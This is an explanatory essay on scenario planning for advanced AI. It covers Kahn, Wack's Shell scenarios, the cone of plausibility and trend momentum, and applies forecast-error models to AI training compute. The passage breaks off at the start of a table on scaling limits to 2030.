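# Scenario planning for advanced AI: telling trends with momentum from contingent and preferred futures

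## What is scenario planning, and how does it differ from forecasting?

Scenario planning is a way to prepare decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe several different futures and check how a plan would fare in each. Unlike a forecaster, who tries to say what will happen, a scenario planner tries to find out whether a decision would still look sensible if something else happened. Military analysts in the United States developed the method in the 1950s, planners at an oil company made it famous in the 1970s, and researchers now apply it to many subjects, including artificial intelligence.

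The word "scenario" has no settled definition. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) combines claims already in the literature instead of proposing a new definition: a scenario concerns the future, refers to external forces, is possible and plausible, and takes the form of a story. For planning, a scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, with the assumptions that lead there. The assumptions matter as much as the story, because a description of an office without clerks is of little use to a planner who cannot tell what would have to happen first.

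### One question as a forecast and as three scenarios

One example is the question of how much office work AI systems will do unaided in 2030. "Unaided" means that no person does part of the task or checks the result before it goes out. The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

A forecaster might answer 25% of office hours, with an 80% chance that the true share lies between 10% and 45%. In 2031 a statistician can measure the share and compare. The answer is a *forecast* because it is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability, that somebody can later score. One miss proves little, but if a forecaster gives a hundred such ranges an 80% chance each, about eighty should contain the true value.

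A scenario planner asked how much office work AI will do unaided by 2030 might answer with three short stories. In the first, companies keep adopting AI at the present pace under the present rules, and by 2030 AI systems handle routine correspondence and bookkeeping without human help, which amounts to about a quarter of office hours. In the second, AI systems become reliable on week-long jobs, insurers agree to cover their mistakes, companies reorganise around them, and the share passes one half. In the third, a run of expensive failures leads legislatures to require a named person to approve every contract, payment and letter. The unaided share stays below a tenth, although the AI systems are just as capable as in the second story.

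These three stories make up a *scenario set*, a small group of scenarios that planners build to compare with one another. The factors that make the stories differ (reliability, insurance, legislation, public trust) are *drivers*. The first story is the *baseline*, or projected future, which follows if present trends and policies continue. A college deciding whether to open a two-year bookkeeping course can now test the decision against each story. The course may look fine in the third, doubtful in the first and hopeless in the second, in which case the college might prefer a shorter course that it can change every year. It can reach that conclusion without settling which story is right. Unlike the single figure of 25%, the comparison also shows that the same technology can go with very different amounts of unaided work, depending on what lawmakers do.

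Traditional scenario methods normally produce two to eight scenarios, according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019). At least one famous practitioner came to think that six was far too many.

### Kahn at RAND

Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the American military, in 1947. He was a physicist who specialised in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability from random trials instead of exact counting. His stock example was that checking every possible shuffle in solitaire would take more than a lifetime, but anyone can estimate the chance of winning by playing a thousand games and counting the wins.

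Kahn grew wary of his own tools. According to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), he complained that analysts often had to idealise a problem so heavily to make it calculable that the answer was worth less than a reasonable guess about the real problem. In a 1957 RAND draft, he and Irwin Mann distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. "Statistical uncertainty" comes from random fluctuation, which mathematics handles well. "Real uncertainty", which no number of simulated games can remove, arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things. They disagree, for instance, about how to weigh civilian against military lives.

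Kahn used scenarios to address the second sort. He described them as hypothetical sequences of events that explore how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The second question is easy to overlook, but it makes a scenario more than a prediction told as a story, because it directs attention to the points where somebody could still choose. Kahn left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, a think tank that began selling this kind of study to companies in 1964 for between $5,000 and $25,000 a year.

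### Wack at Shell

In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell introduced a planning system that covered the next six years and was based on the assumption of "more of the same". Pierre Wack, an economist at its French subsidiary, knew of Kahn's approach and tried it out. In *Scenarios*, his later account, Wack (1985) observed that forecasts are quite often right, because the world often does not change much, but that they fail when it does, which is when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, for example, five prominent American forecasters gave a median prediction of 2.1% economic growth for 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

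The French trial did not go especially well. Wack's team took two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, and combined their possible outcomes into four scenarios. Each scenario pointed to a different, rather simplistic strategy, and managers had no basis for choosing between them. The first scenarios the planners showed Shell's top management had the same defect. They were internally consistent and covered a wide range of outcomes, but led to no action. Wack used the term "first-generation" for scenarios like these, which restate what everybody already knows to be uncertain. The exercise still proved useful because, while studying how the uncertainties affected one another, the planners noticed that some of the outcomes they had treated as uncertain were not.

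### Predetermined elements and critical uncertainties

Wack used the term *predetermined element* for a development already under way whose consequences will appear in every scenario. He illustrated the idea with the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin, the river will flood within two days at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, then three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict the flood, because its cause has already occurred. A *critical uncertainty* is a driver that matters greatly and could go either way, so scenarios differ on it.

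Forecasting, on this view, is a limiting case. Strictly speaking, Wack wrote, one can forecast the future only when all of its elements are predetermined, and there are seldom enough of them for that. (There are always some, which is why planning is not hopeless either.)

By about 1971, the conditions for a disruption of the oil supply were already in place. Wack's team examined how much oil each exporting country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend. Saudi Arabia had the reserves but could not spend the income, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Iran could spend the income, but its reserves fell steeply relative to its production in all four of the early scenarios, so it would eventually want higher prices more than higher volumes. Meanwhile, demand was rising. The planners concluded that a disruption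 was coming in every scenario, but they did not know when it would start, how far prices would rise, or how governments would respond.

To show managers how much their business-as-usual outlook took for granted, the team wrote it up as a scenario called the "three miracles", after the three things it required. Oil producers would have to pump against their own interest. No war or accident could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to absorb one. Explorers would also have to find the necessary reserves in every oil province, and Shell's exploration staff put the chance of that at 30% for each one. Wack said only that the chance of succeeding in all of them was very small, but with just four provinces and independent odds, it would be 0.3 to the fourth power, or less than 1%.

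The river analogy overstates how predictable Iran's oil policy was. Hydrologists know how fast water runs downhill, but Wack had to infer what Iran's government would see as its interest, and governments sometimes misjudge their interests. As a safeguard, he asked what could prevent the outcome that seemed inevitable. He considered and ruled out two possibilities: an oil discovery on the scale of the Middle East in a country able to spend the proceeds, and the seizure of the producers by the consuming countries. The same check applies to AI. The owners of a half-built data centre will almost certainly finish it, but what they will run in it and who will be allowed to use it are less certain. Burt and Wright remark in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* that this half of Wack's scheme, identifying what is predetermined, has received little attention. It is harder than listing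 uncertainties, which anyone can do.

Shell's 1972 scenarios anticipated an oil disruption but placed it in 1975, and the embargo came in October 1973. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on the scenarios. Fosbrook traces the later legend that Shell foresaw the oil crises to business journalism that insisted scenarios were not predictions while celebrating Wack as a man who saw the future. Fosbrook also considers the link between the scenarios and Shell's results questionable, and cites former Shell planners who call the story an urban legend. According to a 2013 retrospective in Harvard Business Review, prediction was never really the purpose. The Shell case shows in unusual detail how the method works, but it is weak evidence that the method improves a company's results, because Wack, the main source, was also in charge of the planning.

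### Three kinds of scenario

Kahn and Wack used scenarios to ask what could happen. Other people use the word "scenario" for answers to other questions. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) classifies scenarios by what the user wants to know.

| Kind | Question | Applied to office work in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | What share will AI systems do unaided if adoption goes on as now? |
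| Exploratory | What can happen? | What could push the share above a half, or hold it below a tenth? |
| Normative | How can a specific target be reached? | How could a country automate half of this work without leaving clerks unemployed? |

Each kind has two versions. Predictive work includes plain forecasts and "what-if" studies, which predict the outcome if a specified event occurs. Exploratory scenarios deal with either external forces that the user cannot control or the consequences of the user's own strategies. Normative scenarios describe how to reach a target. If adjusting present arrangements would be enough, they describe those adjustments. If not, planners work backwards from the desired future to the changes it would require, which they call backcasting.

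The typology includes predictions because so many practitioners count them as scenarios, although, according to the same source, early scenario writers such as Kahn would have refused to. Kahn's narrower usage is safer for AI, where readers can easily mistake a vivid story about 2030 for a forecast. The distinction between exploratory and normative scenarios matters for a similar reason. A *preferred future* is one that somebody judges desirable, however likely it is, and a reader who finds one in a set of exploratory scenarios may take a hope for a finding. One study can contain predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios, provided its readers can tell which is which.

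### The terms that AI adds

*Advanced AI* means general-purpose AI at or beyond the present frontier, including systems that would match people at most cognitive work. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually refers to the upper part of that range, but it has no agreed threshold. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, treats generality as a spectrum, with systems becoming more general as their tasks become vaguer and richer and the domain of those tasks less well defined. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore be drawing the line at different points on the spectrum.

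A more concrete yardstick comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, has the AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time the people needed. In simplified form the curve is

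$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon at 50%, since $p = 1/2$ when $t = h$. With a horizon of two hours, the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not follow that the system works for two hours, or that it could take over any two hours of somebody's job. Nor is half the time good enough for unaided office work. If $\beta$ is 1, the horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%, thirty minutes instead of two hours, and an employer may well want better than 80%. Whether such measurements support extrapolation is a separate and much-disputed matter.

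*Deep uncertainty* is a present-day term close to Kahn's "real uncertainty". It exists where the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, how causes lead to effects, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The effect of AGI on employment is deeply uncertain in all three respects, while a roulette wheel is uncertain but not deeply so.

### Why planners turn to scenarios for AI

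Part of the reason is that experts disagree widely about AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, bases its case for scenario planning on a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, who warned readers against treating their respondents as accurate forecasters. Answers to many questions differed so much that most had to be wrong, and averaging them did not help because they also changed with the wording of the question. Debate does not seem to resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought subject experts together with "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, and rewarded them for persuading one another. After months of debate, the two groups remained far apart on the risk of human extinction from AI. Avin adds that surveys record what people think but not why, so every estimate in a survey could be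 wrong in the same way.

Forecasts about AI have a short and mixed track record. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament on AI progress in 2019, and one analysis found that its forecasts only narrowly beat chance. A separate analysis of different AI questions found better results. Convergence Analysis gives a Brier score of 0.207 for the yes-or-no questions, which is modestly better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so perfect foresight scores 0 and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. These results are several years old, and they cover only questions that have already resolved, which tend to be short-range. Hardly any forecasters have a record yet on the questions that matter most to planners, such as the state of office work ten years after a forecast. These questions also lack an obvious class of past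 events from which to take a base rate, the frequency forecasters normally start from.

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. A strategy rarely works in every scenario, so planners eventually have to ask which scenarios are likelier. They can use the scenarios to identify which questions are worth forecasting.

Organizations still have to make decisions despite this uncertainty. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026) lists the arrival of AI, alongside abrupt changes in tariffs and forced migration, among the conditions that businesses now have to plan under. A government revising its school curriculum is in the same position. In 1973, Wack's team at Shell was sure that the disruption would come but did not know when. They wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which they did not believe, in which it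 came five or fifteen years late. It took about five years to bring a new oil facility into service and about fifteen to pay one off. The planners could then estimate how much Shell would regret having prepared too early, and managers could take that into account without first agreeing on when the crisis would come.

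## How does the cone of plausibility sort possible futures?

The *cone of plausibility* is a diagram and procedure for deciding how far a planner's three or four scenarios may depart from the present. Scenarios that all stay close to current trends test very little, but nobody can plan for them if anything imaginable is allowed. The tip of the cone is the present, its length is time, and its width at any date is the range of futures the planner considers plausible for that date. The cone widens because more can change in fifteen years than in one.

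Army planners and intelligence analysts use the cone to build scenarios. Futurists, who study possible futures professionally, use a very similar drawing to classify ideas about the future, so the two uses are easy to confuse.

### Taylor's cone

Charles Taylor, a futurist at the US Army War College, taught the cone to officers who were used to thinking a few days, weeks or months ahead. In the exercise described in *Creating Strategic Visions* (Taylor, 1990), each officer picked one trend from a list of current strategic trends and researched it for several weeks. The officer then wrote down the trend's consequences one after another, so that other people could check each link, and stopped at a "focus plane", a slice through the cone at a chosen date, in this case fifteen years ahead. (The cone also opens backwards, because the officer can trace a trend to its origin in the same way.) The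 other officers then criticised the result, asking among other things whether it allowed for the effects of trends on one another.

Taylor created several scenarios by letting a different kind of trend dominate each one. His drawing has four driver trends (technological, political, economic and sociological), and each supplies the leading theme of one scenario at the focus plane. A dominant trend can bend a weaker one, and some trends merge or stop.

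Taylor put *wild cards* outside the cone. These are events that planners judge unlikely but that would change the whole picture if they happened. He says a wild card becomes the driver for a time and overwhelms most of the scenarios. His drawing shows four: a major war, a disaster, a worldwide depression, and the Soviet Union becoming a democracy. Taylor's text is dated October 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved fourteen months later. That was not quite the event he had drawn, but it was close enough to show that the edge of a cone marks what its author was prepared to defend at the time, which can be much narrower than what could happen.

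*Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (Taylor, 1993) offered planners a set of plausible scenarios for testing policies before adopting them. Its cone runs from 1990 to 2025, according to *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022), which compared fourteen such drawings. Taylor's cone again has four scenarios inside and four wild cards outside.

The version of the method for intelligence analysts projects a baseline and then varies its assumptions. People often describe the method in general this way, but Taylor's 1990 procedure has neither step.

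### The analysts' version

Dhami and Önkal, who study scenario techniques in intelligence work, illustrate this version with a question from before the 2016 British referendum: what would follow for the United Kingdom by 2020 if it left the European Union in 2017? The analyst first lists five drivers and writes one assumption beside each. The assumptions are that trade with the EU will shrink and cost more, trade with other countries will gradually grow, immigration and British influence in the world will both fall significantly, and economic regulation will become lighter. Together, they give the baseline, a country with a slightly weaker economy and less influence.

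The analyst then changes an assumption or two and works out what follows. Dhami and Önkal show this step by example but give no rule for how many assumptions to change. If Britain secures free trade with the EU and stronger ties elsewhere, it becomes prosperous and respected. If it lacks the bargaining power to make good deals elsewhere, the economy suffers. The wild card is that Scotland leaves the United Kingdom, takes its oil and rejoins the EU.

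This method improves on Taylor's procedure because each alternative departs from the baseline at a known place. A reader who finds a scenario unconvincing can identify the wrong assumption instead of disputing the whole story.

The example also has a flaw, because it states the assumption that immigration will fall but never varies it. Immigration falls in the baseline and in both alternatives, which differ only on whether the fall does any good. Dhami and Önkal work through the same question with a second technique, which requires the analyst to delete or amend any driver that does not distinguish the scenarios. Immigration failed that test, so they renamed it "effect of low immigration", which fixed the assumption more firmly. Britain left the EU in January 2020, and by 2023 net immigration was at a record high. The example was teaching material, not a real assessment, but the mistake is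 easy to make.

### A worked cone: software work in 2030

The same procedure works for questions about AI, such as how much software work companies will hand over to AI agents by 2030. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a job in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, instead of answering a single question. One possible measure is the share of changes to companies' software that an agent writes and that go into use without any person having read the code. Someone could count these changes, though the measure is strict. A company whose agents write all its code has handed over nothing by this measure if its staff read every line.

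The assumptions and figures below are illustrations, not estimates. The names "Trusted checks" and "Costly agents" are labels for the two alternatives.

| Driver | Baseline | Trusted checks | Costly agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on long jobs | Agents usually finish jobs that would take a programmer several weeks | As baseline | As baseline |
| Price of running agents | Well below a programmer's pay for the same job | As baseline | Above it for most long jobs |
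| Automatic checking of code | Improves, but still misses serious faults | Catches faults as well as an experienced reviewer | As baseline |
| Liability for faults | The company that supplies the software pays, as now | As baseline | Damages are far higher if nobody read the code |
| Share of changes in use unread | 30% | 75% | Under 10% |

In the baseline scenario, agents write most of the code and programmers spend their days reading it. Companies release small fixes and internal tools without anyone reading the code, because a fault there does little harm. They still have a person read the code that handles payments, medical records and anything else that could lead to a lawsuit.

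"Trusted checks" changes one assumption. The company is still liable for faults, but automatic checks now catch as many of them as its reviewers did, so it stops paying people to read code. The remaining programmers mostly decide what the software should do. The analyst should check whether the other assumptions still hold. If automatic checks became that good, courts might start to treat a company that skipped them as negligent, and the liability row would need rewriting too.

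"Costly agents" changes two assumptions. Demand for computing power exceeds supply, so suppliers raise their prices, and legislatures increase the damages for faults in code that nobody read. Companies use agents only for short, supervised jobs, and the share of code that nobody reads is less than a third of the baseline's. Because both assumptions change at once, the scenario cannot show which had the larger effect. To find out, an analyst has to write another version in which only the price changes.

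The wild card could be a flaw that somebody hides in a popular coding agent, which then copies it into the products of thousands of companies before anyone notices. Companies would switch their agents off for months, regardless of the price, the checks or the law. This event belongs outside the cone only while the group considers it unlikely. A security specialist might well object and ask to move it inside as a fifth driver.

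It is tempting to treat the baseline as what will probably happen. Suppose the group gives each of the four baseline assumptions an 80% chance of holding and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41,$$

while the chance that one particular assumption fails and the other three hold is

$$0.8^3 \times 0.2 \approx 0.10.$$

The baseline is thus four times as likely as any single one-change alternative, and exactly as likely as all four combined. It is still more likely than not to be wrong somewhere. Gall and colleagues quote Herman Kahn's shorter version of this point, "the most likely future isn't". Assuming independence is a simplification, since a shortage of computing power would probably affect both price and reliability, but the general point still holds.

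### Voros's futures cone

The other use of the cone developed separately. In 1978 Norman Henchey sorted futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew those classes as a cone in 1994, in an article about the future of health. Joseph Voros, then a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia, began adapting their drawing in 2000 and learned only some years later that Taylor had published a cone first. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) gives the fullest version. The table runs from the centre of the cone outwards, with examples that continue the software case.

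| Class | The judgement | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | The default, business as usual | Extrapolation of the past through the present | The baseline above |
| Probable | Likely to happen | Current trends | An unread share somewhat above or below the baseline |
| Plausible | Could happen | Present understanding of how the world works | "Trusted checks" or "Costly agents" |
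| Possible | Might happen | Knowledge that nobody has yet but somebody might gain | A way to prove that a huge program does what its owner intended |
| Preposterous | Will never happen | A conviction that the idea is ridiculous or impossible | Companies give up software altogether |

The broadest class, the *potential*, contains every future, including those nobody has imagined. The classes are nested, so a probable future is also plausible and possible. Voros added the preposterous class because some people refused, at times vehemently, even to consider certain ideas, and the older cone had no class for those ideas.

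Taylor placed all wild cards outside the cone, but for Voros any future outside the probable class could in principle count as one, so some wild cards are plausible. A group that uses the term needs to agree on which meaning it intends.

Each class is somebody's judgement at a particular moment, so the same future can change class. Voros's example is the Moon landing of 1969, which moved through most of the classes from preposterous to projected and then into history. Physical law stayed the same throughout, but engineers learned how to build the rockets, an American president decided in 1961 that the country would go, and Congress paid for it. People who wanted the landing to happen therefore caused much of the movement between classes. Because futures can change class, a cone needs a date on it, and a cone about AI probably needs redrawing more often than most.

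The *preferable* class is not nested like the others because it concerns what ought to happen rather than what will, could or might happen. Voros draws it as a region that can overlap every class from projected to preposterous, since one person may be content with the way things are going and another may want something that everybody else finds absurd. In the software case, a company's shareholders might prefer "Trusted checks", a programmers' union might prefer "Costly agents", and a regulator who wants a person answerable for every important change might prefer the baseline. Evidence that one of these futures is more likely than the others would not settle whose preference is right.

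Some versions of the cone blur the distinction between likely and preferred futures. One that Gall and colleagues reproduce puts the preferable region where the probable and the plausible meet, which implies that people only want futures that are fairly likely. Their own revised cone labels the region as preferred "by Group X due to Reasons Y+Z", a clumsy phrase that correctly ties the preference to a particular group and its reasons. Preferences can also enter through the choice of alternatives. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (2022), people trained to use the cone typically produced a baseline, a best case and a worst case. "Best" and "worst" are value judgments, so two analysts who agree on every assumption can still disagree about which case is which. Backcasting, which works backward from a preferred future, is a separate exercise.

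### The futures triangle

The cone sorts futures by how believable they are, not by what would cause them. Its plausible class can therefore include both an outcome that depends on machines already built and one that depends on next year's election. The futurist Sohail Inayatullah's *futures triangle* deals with causes. Its three corners are the *push of the present* (trends and drivers now at work), the *weight of the past* (whatever resists change, such as habits, institutions and old investments) and the *pull of the future* (images of the future that people hold and act on). Users list the forces at each corner and ask what future could result from the tension between them.

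For software in 2030, falling costs and improving agents push towards change. Decades of old code that few people understand and approval procedures that assume a human author weigh against it. The image of a company that needs hardly any programmers also pulls executives towards change, and they may reorganise before the agents are good enough.

These forces correspond poorly to trend momentum, contingency and preference. Some push is momentum, but a trend can also push hard today only because investors renew their support every year, and they have yet to decide whether to keep doing so. The triangle also puts momentum against change in the opposite corner from momentum for change. Old code, for example, keeps slowing companies down because of causes already in place, which is what momentum means.

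Pull comes closer to preference, but people also act on images of the future that they fear. A company may rush to adopt agents, for example, because its managers fear a rival that already has them. A future can also be preferred and exert no pull, if nobody acts on it.

The triangle has no corner for contingency. A court ruling that could go either way, or an accident that has not happened, is not yet a push, a weight or a pull, though it may become one afterward. If trends with momentum are the push and preferred futures are the pull, only the weight of the past is left to pair with contingency, and it is close to the opposite. The triangle helps planners find forces that a list of trends leaves out, especially resistance, but they still have to ask whether each force depends on a choice that somebody has yet to make.

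### How much of this is a method?

Taylor called the cone a process, but later users claim less for it. Gall and colleagues warn against mistaking it for a way of developing scenarios. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility*, a guide from the provincial government of Alberta, tells groups to write their scenarios first and then plot how far each one departs from the probable future. Both are right that drawing a cone doesn't produce scenarios. In the analysts' version, the scenarios come from the list of drivers and assumptions, which would be just as good without the cone. The guide does say that the cone lets a group include as many uncertainties as it needs, unlike the common method of crossing two critical uncertainties to get four scenarios.

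The drawings also differ. Of the eleven features that Gall and colleagues found in their fourteen cones, nine appear in only some of them. In all fourteen, time runs in a straight line and the range of futures widens. Critics object that the straight line suggests every future connects smoothly to the present, which leaves no room for a rupture. Gall and colleagues accept the criticism and know of no version that solves the problem.

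A more serious difficulty is that the edges of the cone have no agreed probabilities. One group may draw the limit of the plausible at a chance of one in ten and another at one in a thousand, yet their drawings will look the same. It is also unclear whether people distinguish between the classes when they make estimates. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) told 264 people with university degrees the median British house price, £264,244, and showed them diagrams of what drives it. They then asked each person for a high and a low estimate of the price one year ahead. Some had to give "probable" values, others "plausible" or "surprising" ones. The average gap between high and low was roughly £75,000 for "probable", £90,000 for "plausible" and £190,000 for "surprising". When the same people estimated deaths from Covid-19,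 the difference between "plausible" and "probable" was too small to distinguish from chance.

The participants were not experts, and the exercise came from a different scenario method. If the result carries over, many of the people who have to apply the cone barely distinguish probable from plausible futures, though much of the cone depends on that distinction. The result also gives some support to Voros's habit of widening a discussion one class of futures at a time until he asks which "impossible" things might happen, because the wording of the question does change how far people are willing to look.

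Defenders of the cone can concede that its judgements are subjective and answer that its purpose is to get assumptions written down. People will judge some futures implausible with or without a cone, and unwritten judgements are harder to correct. *On examining Preposterous! futures*, a post on Voros's blog, The Voroscope, traces most verdicts of "impossible" to an unspoken assumption and recommends finding it and checking whether it still holds. Taylor similarly argued that nobody can tell whether a fifteen-year projection is right when it is made, but a reader can examine the reasoning behind it.

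This argument justifies the analysts' table but does little to justify the picture alone, because a cone with four dots and no list of assumptions contains nothing to check. Even the table only helps if someone questions each row, as the immigration example shows. In the software case, the assumption that "the price of running agents stays well below a programmer's pay" is clear, and anyone can check it against price lists every year. But readers can't tell from it whether the price is low because the machines are already built and paid for, or because investors are covering the suppliers' losses and could stop.

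## How can one tell which AI trends have momentum?

A rising trend has momentum if its causes are already in place, as when builders are working through orders that customers have already paid for. The trend would look the same on a chart if it depended on investors renewing their support every year, but it would not have momentum. A planner can look for momentum by examining a trend's causes or by checking how long similar trends have lasted.

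### What keeps a trend going

The most obvious cause of momentum is money already spent. An owner who has paid for a data centre's land, building and half its chips would lose much of that money by stopping, so even a pessimistic owner usually finishes. Long lead times strengthen the effect. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Most sites of that size due to open by the end of 2027 must therefore be under construction already. The same delay prevents anyone from adding much capacity quickly if demand exceeds expectations.

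Feedback can also sustain a trend. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has written AI scenarios, describes a loop in which better hardware allows bigger models, which attract investment that pays for more hardware. It adds that none of these trends is guaranteed to continue. The loop can also reverse, since disappointing models would discourage investment and leave less money for hardware. A self-reinforcing trend may therefore break more sharply than one without feedback.

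A trend is also more likely to continue if many independent actors contribute to it, because one of them can quit without much effect. AI meets this condition only in part. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies owned about 71% of that computing power, and *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that Nvidia chips supplied more than 60%. These companies also depend on the same investors, so a loss of investor confidence could make them all cut back in the same quarter.

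### Hughes's technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of *technological momentum* in a 1983 book on the growth of electric power systems. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that Hughes thought social pressures and constraints shape a technology's course along with inventors' discoveries, and that a technology does not drive itself. Systems gain momentum as they grow. A large power system has generating stations, trained engineers, companies and customers organised around it, and changing its direction means changing them too. A young system has few of these attachments and is easier to redirect.

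*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. A determinist would expect a technology to be unstoppable from the start, whereas Hughes holds that momentum builds over time and that people can still overcome it, although this becomes harder. In its introduction to a book of essays on this dispute, to which Hughes contributed, MIT's STS program (1994) reports that historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally consider them social products, open to democratic control. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) concluded that people who want to direct technological change have to master its social, political and economic side as well as the engineering.

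Some parts of AI have much more momentum than others. The chip factories, power contracts and data centres together already resemble one of the large technological systems Hughes described. The customs and laws about what an AI agent may do without supervision are only a few years old and could still develop in several directions.

### How far trend forecasts usually miss

Hughes's approach requires a judgement about each system. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took a statistical route and measured how far simple trend forecasts had missed in the past. They worked with the logarithm of a technology's unit cost, so that equal steps mean equal percentage changes, and modelled it as a random walk with drift:

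$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the log cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change (the drift), and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$ (the volatility). In a random walk, a bad year shifts the level permanently, so shocks accumulate, whereas under an ordinary trend line the technology is expected to return to the line.

A forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the gap between the actual and the forecast log cost, and $\hat{K}$ is the estimated volatility, then for $m$ above 3 the expected value of $\mathcal{E}^2/\hat{K}^2$ is

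$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\,\bigl(\tau + \tau^2/m\bigr).$$

The first term in the bracket, $\tau$, comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second, $\tau^2/m$, comes from error in estimating the drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the volatility as well.

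Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from past dates, using only the data available then, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer, starting from every possible year. Each forecast used five yearly changes and looked up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives. The main reason seems to be that good years and bad years each tend to come in runs, and a version of the model that allowed for this matched the data. Longer records also reduced the errors, as expected.

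The result is encouraging for extrapolation, but the choice of sample makes trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This was reasonable because they wanted to study improving technologies, but a forecaster who has seen a technology improve for ten years does not know whether the next ten will put it among those dropped.

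The model also leaves out causes. *Wright's law* is a rival rule in which costs fall with cumulative production instead of with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules' forecasts and found that they missed in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases. Planners therefore often can't tell from past data whether a cost would keep falling if production stopped.

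### A forecast of training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Epoch AI, it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Grok 4 may no longer hold the record, but its figure is an adequate starting point.

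Five more years at that rate multiply the figure by $5^5 = 3{,}125$, which gives about $1.6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP in mid-2030. The record from 2020 to 2025 contains five yearly changes, so $m = 5$ and $\tau = 5$. The volatility has to be assumed. The value here is $K = 0.4$, close to the 0.38 that Farmer and Lafond measured for DRAM, a common kind of computer memory. The formula then gives

$$\frac{4}{2}\left(5 + \frac{25}{5}\right) = 20,$$

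and a typical error of $0.4 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 1.79$ on the log scale. Since $e^{1.79} \approx 6$, the forecast could easily be six times too high or too low, a range from about $2.6 \times 10^{29}$ to $9 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. If the squared error is really twice as large, as in the tests, the factor becomes about 13. For a forecast only one year ahead, the original formula gives a factor of 1.9. With ten yearly changes on record instead of five, the five-year factor would be 3.5.

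These factors depend heavily on the assumed volatility. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Extending their fitted line to a trend as fast as training compute gives a volatility of about 1.24 and an error factor of more than 250. This extrapolation is hardly reliable, because the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, changed only about half as fast as training compute on the log scale. But the factor of six also rests on an assumed volatility. They also tested only costs, whereas training compute is a quantity that depends on how much companies choose to spend.

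Assuming that training compute has momentum mostly means assuming that training budgets do. According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar is rising 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the whole growth in training compute, and spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a log scale. If the budget for the largest run had stopped growing in 2025 while chips kept improving at the same rate, training compute would grow about sevenfold by 2030 instead of 3,000-fold.

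### Limits on scaling to 2030

A random walk has no upper limit, so a forecaster has to look for physical limits separately. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing at its then-estimated rate of fourfold a year. It estimated the largest training run that each possible bottleneck would allow by 2030.

| Possible limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
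|---|---|
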